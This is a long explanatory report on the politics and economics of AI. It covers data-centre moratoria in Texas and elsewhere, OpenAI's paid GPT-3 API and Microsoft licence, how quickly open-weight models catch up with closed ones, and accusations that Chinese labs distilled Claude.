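According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), the audit covered developers' owners, finances, power and water use, and plans to limit harm to neighbours. ERCOT postponed its first joint study of large users and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid.

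On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas turbines need air permits, so this order could block sites that generate their own power, which the first order might not have covered. Two campaign groups soon found that the agency was still approving some permits. The agency said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

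Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. The environmental agency was issuing permits again thirteen days later. The first seems to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

Some news reports treated this as the end of the whole pause, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and could extend the pause or impose a new one.

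The delay probably set back the strongest projects less than the headline suggests. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects requesting 302 gigawatts from its first study and conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in the top tier. The pause also did not stop construction already under way. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, builders had delivered six of the eight buildings by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around the start of November.

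### Moratoria and the November elections

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban in April. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have adopted bans or pauses, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but many of them had few planned data centres to block. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity in all of Maine, and no advanced projects in four Indiana counties with moratoria.

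On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against the developers, and that citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the measures.

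Voters in two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans on data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure forbids, for ten years, centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many other measures only limit size, often to 25 megawatts, or pause approvals, for example for 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the votes mainly affect later projects.

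These places also chose to hold a vote, usually because a dispute had already begun, so 77% is not an estimate of national opinion.

### Objections to data centres and objections to AI

In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and the pollster Embold Research, 75% of Americans surveyed said they would oppose a data centre near where they live. A year earlier, opinion had been roughly evenly split. People who oppose a nearby data centre may still support building one elsewhere, or use AI every day.

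In May the same pollster had surveyed 4,118 registered voters by text message about who was to blame for higher electricity prices. Heatmap reported that 62% of Democrats blamed data centres "a lot", compared with 40% of Republicans who identified as MAGA and 45% of other Republicans. Voters aged 18 to 34 were the most critical, with 67% giving that answer, compared with 44% of those over 65.

Polls about AI itself don't directly measure opposition to data centres. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said it made them more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two,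 so the result doesn't show which one they cared about.

Opponents in local disputes mostly give practical reasons. Water came up in more than 40% of the contested cases that Heatmap Pro reviewed, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Developers can address many of these objections with money or better engineering. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, and in October President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend". Neither proposal would satisfy people who fear losing their jobs to AI or think AGI is dangerous.

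Local complaints can restrict frontier AI more than other computing. A 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the huge campuses where companies train their largest models, regardless of what the voters who approved the cap think of AGI.

### How much local vetoes limit AI development

A company that needs one new site can be refused at several sites and still build. If each contested site has a 50% chance of going ahead, roughly the recent rate in Heatmap Pro's data, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With five sites, it is 97%. By contrast, a single refusal can stop a public project that needs a chain of approvals. The calculation assumes that refusals are independent, but an order like Abbott's affects hundreds of sites at once. Large companies also need many sites, and each failure delays them.

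Companies plan for refusals by buying land in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that developers often withdraw before a formal vote, so that other counties can't cite a rejection, and then move the project or submit a new design. Other developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take seven to ten years in some cities. These plants need air permits and draw new complaints about pollution.

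Companies that move data centre projects abroad can face local opposition there too. Opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Scotland has frozen planning permission for very large new centres, and officials in Seoul announced that new sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

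Total capacity keeps growing despite local opposition. According to *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* in Dagens PS, Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, even though it expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time. Banks now check local support before they lend, which should favour developers with money and experience. Limits on new sites also make existing data centres more valuable, so local opposition may protect the companies that built first from later competitors.

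Stopping construction nationwide would take an act of Congress. The House could end the Super Collider in 1993 by refusing to renew its funding, but the national moratorium on data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have to pass both chambers. President Trump, who has told developers to "MAKE DEALS, and get them built!", would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto.

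## GPT-3 and the paid API

A company normally decides who may use its models, although local officials can decide where it builds the computers that produce them. OpenAI settled on its approach to access between February 2019 and September 2020, when it went from publishing GPT-2's weights in stages to charging for access to GPT-3 and licensing the model to Microsoft.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version of it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training (also called its weights), and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that it had been unsure whether people would use the model for things like writing phishing emails. It therefore chose a "staged release", publishing larger versions over several months and looking for signs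 of abuse after each. Much of the press and social media dismissed this as a publicity stunt. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and published the full model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model*.

Outsiders tried to reproduce the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on a copy, using computers that Google lent to researchers for free. He planned to publish it in July 2019 and asked anyone who objected to change his mind. After talking with OpenAI staff and a safety researcher, he decided to keep it private. He still thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but he wanted developers to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built a dangerous model. His decision had little effect, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the small version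 OpenAI had already published. In August two young researchers from Brown University published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the paper describing it in May 2020, less than two weeks after Microsoft announced the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI, according to TechTalks. The model had existed for some time by then, and Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI held the paper back by about four months. The paper gave the training settings, but this time OpenAI released no weights, not even for a smaller version.

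On 11 June OpenAI opened an API to applicants admitted from a waiting list. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes this first stage as a free two-month private test. Anyone launching an application had to submit it for review first. OpenAI asked who would use it, how somebody might abuse it and how freely it generated text, because an application that writes anything on request is easier to misuse than one that answers questions about a single subject.

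OpenAI began charging for the API on 1 October. It charged by the token, a word or part of a word, and counted both the customer's request and the model's answer. A thousand tokens are about 750 English words. The essayist Gwern Branwen posted the price list on Reddit before OpenAI announced it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* reproduced it.

| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Each extra 1,000 tokens |
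|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | Not offered |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 6 cents |
| Scale | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

These prices worried people who had built things during the free period. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a website that wrote philosophical arguments on request and had used about 400 million tokens in two or three weeks. He expected to pay at least $4,000 a month, according to Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020). Even that would have required a large discount, since 400 million tokens cost about $23,800 on the Build plan. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI seemed willing to make deals. But he thought the prices favoured established companies because they forced start-ups to find income or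 capital early.

### What Microsoft's exclusive licence covered

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI went on selling access to the model through its API, and OpenAI (2020) assured customers that the deal would not affect them. Many people nevertheless took the announcement to mean that only Microsoft could now use GPT-3.

GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that only Microsoft would have access to GPT-3's code and the technical advances behind it. Microsoft could therefore build the model into its own products, while everyone else had to send requests to OpenAI's service, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. The companies did not disclose the terms of the deal, including how much Microsoft paid.

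Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (CNN, 2020). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He thought OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate labs and was still working to benefit humanity.

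*Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Musk repeated his charge of capture in February 2023, after Microsoft had made a much larger investment in OpenAI. He was right that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, which supplied its computers, much of its money and its largest licensing deal. But OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman nine months later without giving Microsoft a vote, which is hard to reconcile with capture in any strict sense. Microsoft also lost some of its control over distribution. By 2026 an API was an ordinary way to buy AI, and OpenAI was selling its models both directly and through the cloud service of Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor.

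### OpenAI's reasons for selling access

When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were expensive and difficult to run, so without an API only large companies could benefit from them. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API, but it could not take back weights once it had published them.

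The revenue argument explains why OpenAI kept the weights. If it had published them, any cloud company could have sold access to GPT-3 for little more than the cost of running it, and OpenAI would have struggled to recover its training costs. It is less certain whether the API made a profit. In *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, another part of his study, Cottier called GPT-3 "almost certainly profitable" because OpenAI had not discontinued it. But a company may keep a loss-making product to learn from its users or impress investors. Sales never freed OpenAI from needing outside funding, since it was still making large losses in 2025.

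The difficulty of running GPT-3 was a good reason to offer an API, but it didn't justify withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have released them as well. The difficulty was also a problem mainly for small users. By 2022 other groups had published models of about GPT-3's size, and Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words with one of them, BLOOM, would cost $240 in rented computing. The same amount cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. However, setting up BLOOM would take a very good computer science graduate about three months. If we assume, for illustration, that those months cost $30,000 in salary, BLOOM would pay off after eight jobs of this size. A small business was therefore better off with the API, while a company that generated text every day would have preferred the weights.

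The evidence is strongest for the ability to stop misuse, though it comes from OpenAI and concerns models later than GPT-3. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI did not show that losing access stopped any attack, and the hackers could have switched to another model.

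OpenAI had found little misuse of GPT-2 before it released the last version, but it could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. An API records every request, so the developer has a much better chance of noticing abuse. The review process also helped OpenAI commercially, because it learned which applications customers wanted and could decide which to allow. The policy alone does not show whether safety or money mattered more, because either would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

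OpenAI had said it would widen access over time, and in November 2021 it dropped the waiting list. It did not publish GPT-3's weights, even after other developers released similar models in 2022 and publishing them would presumably have added little danger. Withholding them fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed OpenAI's lead, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025).

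### What researchers lost without the weights

OpenAI offered some academics free access. By September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI had admitted very few, giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

Even researchers with access to the API faced limits, which AI researcher David Krueger listed in a set of informal notes. They could not examine a model's internal workings, change its architecture or control the details of further training. They also could not use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs, though Krueger thought caution there was probably wise. The API limited how many requests they could run at once, which made large experiments slow.

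Krueger also thought that full access changes how people work. Someone who has the model can play with it on a whim, stumble on unexpected behaviour and try ideas that would not justify an application form. This effect would be difficult to measure, and he admitted that he had not used the API and had spent only a few hours with OpenAI's web version. His point about internal workings doesn't depend on that experience, because the API did not expose the weights.

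Meta's researchers, who published OPT-175B in 2022 as an attempt to replicate GPT-3, similarly argued that restricted access was holding back work on bias, toxic output and reliability. Cottier thought an API was good enough for much of the research on how models behave, because large language models of that period resembled one another and researchers mostly needed to ask them questions. Restricted access therefore most hindered people who wanted to explain or alter a model's behaviour, including some safety researchers.

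### How much OpenAI had to sell

A simple calculation gives the number of tokens OpenAI had to sell before GPT-3 paid for itself:

break-even quantity = fixed cost ÷ (price per token − running cost per token)

Andy Jones's estimates give a fixed cost of $15 million, of which $10 million was labour. A customer who used up a full Build plan paid 4 cents per thousand tokens. OpenAI did not publish its running cost, but Cottier's figure of $240 for 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens, comes to 0.12 cents per thousand. OpenAI would then have had to sell:

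$15,000,000 ÷ ($0.04 − $0.0012) ≈ 387 million blocks of a thousand tokens, or 387 billion tokens

About 3,200 customers on the Build plan would use that much in a year. Tens of thousands of people had applied for access, so this number was ambitious but not absurd.

The calculation assumes that everybody paid the Build price, used the largest model and used up every token in the plan. It also leaves out Microsoft's licence fee and the cost of sales, support and reviewing applications. Its figures for developing and running GPT-3 are probably too low. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million, and he was 90% confident that it cost between $15 million and $130 million. The running cost is for 2022, and he noted that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-3 could be up to six times less efficient than the next generation.

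| Fixed cost | Running cost per 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed | Build customers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 0.12 cents | 387 billion | 3,200 |
| $15 million | 0.72 cents | 457 billion | 3,800 |
| $59 million ($49 million of computing and Jones's $10 million for labour) | 0.12 cents | 1.5 trillion | 12,700 |
| $59 million | 0.72 cents | 1.8 trillion | 15,000 |

The fixed cost mattered far more than the running cost, provided that OpenAI kept its machines busy. A server costs much the same whether or not anyone is using it. If customers had used only a tenth of the capacity, the running cost would have risen from 0.72 cents to 7.2 cents, and OpenAI would have lost money on every token at the Build price. Running costs also became more important as AI products gained users. Cottier first estimated that even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about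 a fifth as much in computing as developing it. In 2023 he reversed this view, concluding that developers of the most commercially successful models spend much more on running them than on training them.

### Was GPT-3's price a form of rent-seeking?

Until OpenAI had sold enough tokens to break even, its margin of almost four cents per thousand tokens only went toward recovering the fixed cost, so none of it was economic rent.

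Any profit after that would have come mainly from being first. Jay Alammar, a machine-learning instructor, said at the time that OpenAI's lead let it charge what it liked, and predicted that competitors would eventually offer lower prices. In August 2021, 14 months after OpenAI opened its service, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced a model of similar size and offered it through its own API. OpenAI's price also fell. In 2022 Cottier quoted $4,000 for 150 million words, which is 2 cents per thousand tokens, half the rate on a full Build plan. Cheaper hardware could explain some of that reduction, but the falling price and new sellers suggest a temporary lead rather than a lasting monopoly.

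"Rent-seeking" does not describe what OpenAI did, since setting a price and signing a private contract required no subsidy, licensing rule or other favour from the government. The Microsoft deal comes closest to a privilege because it gave one company something that others could not buy, but other companies were still free to train their own models, and several did.

### How long it took others to match GPT-3

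Cottier studied nine language models, including GPT-3, to find out how GPT-3's capabilities had spread. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting text, used all of its parameters for each prediction and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Two of the nine did not meet this definition but were useful for comparison. In a wider search that ran to September 2022, he found 12 models besides GPT-3 that did.

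| Model | Developer | Date | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Finished December 2020 | Better | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Published February 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | Published April 2022 | Much better | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Published May 2022 | About 2% less accurate on 14 tests | Approved researchers |
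| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | Published July 2022 | Worse, in Cottier's later view | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | Announced August 2022 | Probably better | Approved applicants |

DeepMind therefore had a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, though it kept Gopher secret for another year. Cottier counted Meta's OPT-175B, which came after 23 months, as the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. It had come close to GPT-3 on standard tests, but readers pointed out that it was noticeably worse at useful tasks, and Cottier replied that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. If so, the first successful replication took longer than 23 months. This doesn't affect his findings about Google and DeepMind, whose models were plainly better than GPT-3.

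Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with a serious interest in machine learning and more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state body. Governments took part by lending or paying for computers. French research agencies provided about €3 million of computing for BLOOM, and a Chinese state-sponsored laboratory supplied computing for one of Baidu's models. Cottier suspected that governments preferred to sponsor existing teams because they found it hard to recruit good researchers themselves. He could not rule out secret projects by intelligence agencies.

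Computing power was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a drop due largely to better chips. On average, projects developing these models spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. EleutherAI was trying to match GPT-3 without a budget and depended on hardware lent by CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its systems. The free hardware was enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters, but not one with 175 billion.

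Google and DeepMind already had the money, computers and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they did not fully appreciate how useful a very large language model would be until they saw GPT-3. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This agrees with what Gwern wrote in 2020 about rivals who could afford to copy GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling.

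Cottier acknowledged that many of his cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and that he had generalized from a few similar models. He also relied on interviews and emails with about 30 experts, and on intuition where he lacked data. The dates and the list of developers are much more certain than his estimates of what would have happened if OpenAI had published more, or less, than it did.

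### Why withholding worked better for GPT-3

OpenAI withheld the weights of both GPT-2 and GPT-3 at first. Outsiders published a full-size version of GPT-2 within six months, but nobody published a model as large as GPT-3 for almost two years.

Training GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much computing as training GPT-2. A student with free or borrowed computers could try to reproduce GPT-2, but reproducing GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost millions of dollars. OpenAI had also published several smaller versions of GPT-2, which gave people models to study and build on. It published no version of GPT-3, so outsiders had to start from the paper.

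OpenAI also withheld the weights of its image generator DALL-E 2, which it announced in April 2022. By August, a much smaller organisation had released Stable Diffusion, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download. Training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-3, on newer chips that did each operation more cheaply. Cottier roughly estimated that it cost one thirty-sixth as much. Withholding weights seems to delay others for long only when a replacement is expensive to train.

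OpenAI's secrecy was also incomplete, since it had published GPT-3's training settings. Cottier estimated that knowing all of them reduces the computing needed to replicate the model by about 8%. NVIDIA's free Megatron code, which several teams used, made the engineering much easier. One of the Brown researchers told Toby Shevlane, who studied how AI developers publish their work, that a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2.

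### Shevlane's account of structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) treats the GPT-3 API as an early example of a general method. AI researchers had mostly argued about which information to publish, such as papers, code or weights. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without owning. A developer can therefore give outsiders controlled access to a model, allowing safe uses and blocking dangerous ones.

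For this to work, the developer must limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought a cloud service could do both much better than software on the user's own computer, which the user can alter.

Structured access lets the developer decide both which uses are dangerous and which competitors, critics and researchers may examine its model. In 2020 no outside body reviewed OpenAI's decisions, so an academic it turned down could not appeal to anyone else.

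A paid API protects the model better than the idea behind it. Shevlane reported that some safety-minded researchers considered the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the weights would have been, because it showed every laboratory the gains from spending more on computing. Public excitement grew mainly after people with API access began posting striking examples on Twitter. These posts advertised the benefits of scale to companies that could afford to build their own models, even though OpenAI kept control of GPT-3.

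## Open-weight models and how fast rivals catch up

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and 14 months passed before another company sold access to a similar model. Since then, several companies have published the weights of far better models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them or sell access to them. How long a developer can profit from a closed model depends on how quickly rivals match it and whether any of them publishes its model's weights.

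### Why companies give models away

Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing its Llama models cost it little revenue. Free models also limited what OpenAI and Google could charge. Zuckerberg hoped outside developers would improve the tools around Llama, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

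Meta's open licence for Llama excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the largest competitors from building on it (Goldman, 2025, *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*).

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its models openly partly to attract staff. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that a lead based on closed technology is temporary, and that publishing earns researchers respect. DeepSeek's cheap V2 model led Chinese technology companies to cut their prices that year. In January 2025 Liang attended a meeting with China's premier on the day DeepSeek published its R1 model. Official favour is valuable to a Chinese company, but the meeting doesn't show that DeepSeek published its weights to get it.

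ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A foreign bank that would never send its records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines.

American companies that sell closed models also want customers like that bank. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Goldman that OpenAI needed an open model for such cases, but couldn't publish one that competed with its paid products. He expected the open model to be big but "not too big". In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scores 150, without releasing the weights.

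The same reasoning helps explain why Meta moved away from open weights. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta then hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new laboratory. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It scores 155 on the index, within three points of the best model then available. A company loses little by giving away a model that trails its rivals, but Muse Spark was good enough to charge for, and Meta was spending far more on data centres than it had in the early days of Llama. Its safety argument may also be sincere, since safety and commercial motives both favoured withholding the weights.

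In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. By releasing Glimmer, Meta can keep some of the developers it attracted with Llama without giving away Muse Spark. Google has long taken a similar approach, selling access to Gemini and publishing the weights of the smaller Gemma models.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It put the lag at four months for January to May 2026.

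To calculate the average lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on a given day. It then finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. It repeats this for every day in the period and averages the results.

The average lag of four months depends on the word "significantly." Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every score. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these samples, even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

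For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind. On the generous test, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores.

Benchmark scores probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).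 Anthropic sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the private test results give it some support.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, published by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap was shrinking on its tests, while it grew slightly on Epoch AI's.

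AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't show how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

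Other measures vary just as much. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's figure of eight months for overall ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
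|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, with models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
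| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the newest model is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

### Published methods, staff and cheaper computing

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Other developers have also become less open. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek scored 32 and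 Meta 31, even though both had published weights, because a company can release a model without disclosing its data or how it was trained.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on unusual programming tasks and finds that Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of this reasoning from users. DeepSeek still published R1, the first strong open model of this kind, only four months later, although R1 did not fully catch up on those tasks. Secrecy may have slowed rivals, since nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up if OpenAI had published its methods. But OpenAI couldn't advertise o1 without showing that the approach worked, so rivals learned which approach to pursue.

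One company's secrecy has limited effect while others publish their methods. DeepSeek, for example, published the method it used for R1, and other laboratories soon built on it. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, software and smaller models make the next large model easier to build. He estimated that one published result, DeepMind's finding that developers should train smaller models on more data, cut the computing cost of a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third.

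Staff who leave a laboratory take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and released Grok-3, a model near the frontier, less than two years later. An employer can sue someone who takes documents, but California, where most American laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid people from joining a competitor.

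Each level of ability also becomes cheaper to reach. Epoch AI's data suggest that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 also has a higher score (133 against 126). Newer chips make each operation cheaper too. These savings make it easier for rivals to match an old model, but don't necessarily help them overtake the newest, because the leaders benefit as well.

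American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to those chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies getting round the controls by renting chips in data centres in third countries. If the rule works, it will make training more expensive for Chinese laboratories, but it won't affect models they have already published.

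### Distillation and theft

Customers who buy access to a model can train their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI generally forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also used the accusation to argue for export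 controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned of sanctions. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

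The public evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That could come from deliberate distillation or from the many Claude answers posted online. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why the model is strong in general but weak at hacking, because Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests and so keep those skills out of its answers. But a company that had put little effort into hacking skills would get the same result.

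The timing also weakens the accusation, because Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left little time to use Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without proof, that Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of published evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February, without relying on Fable 5.

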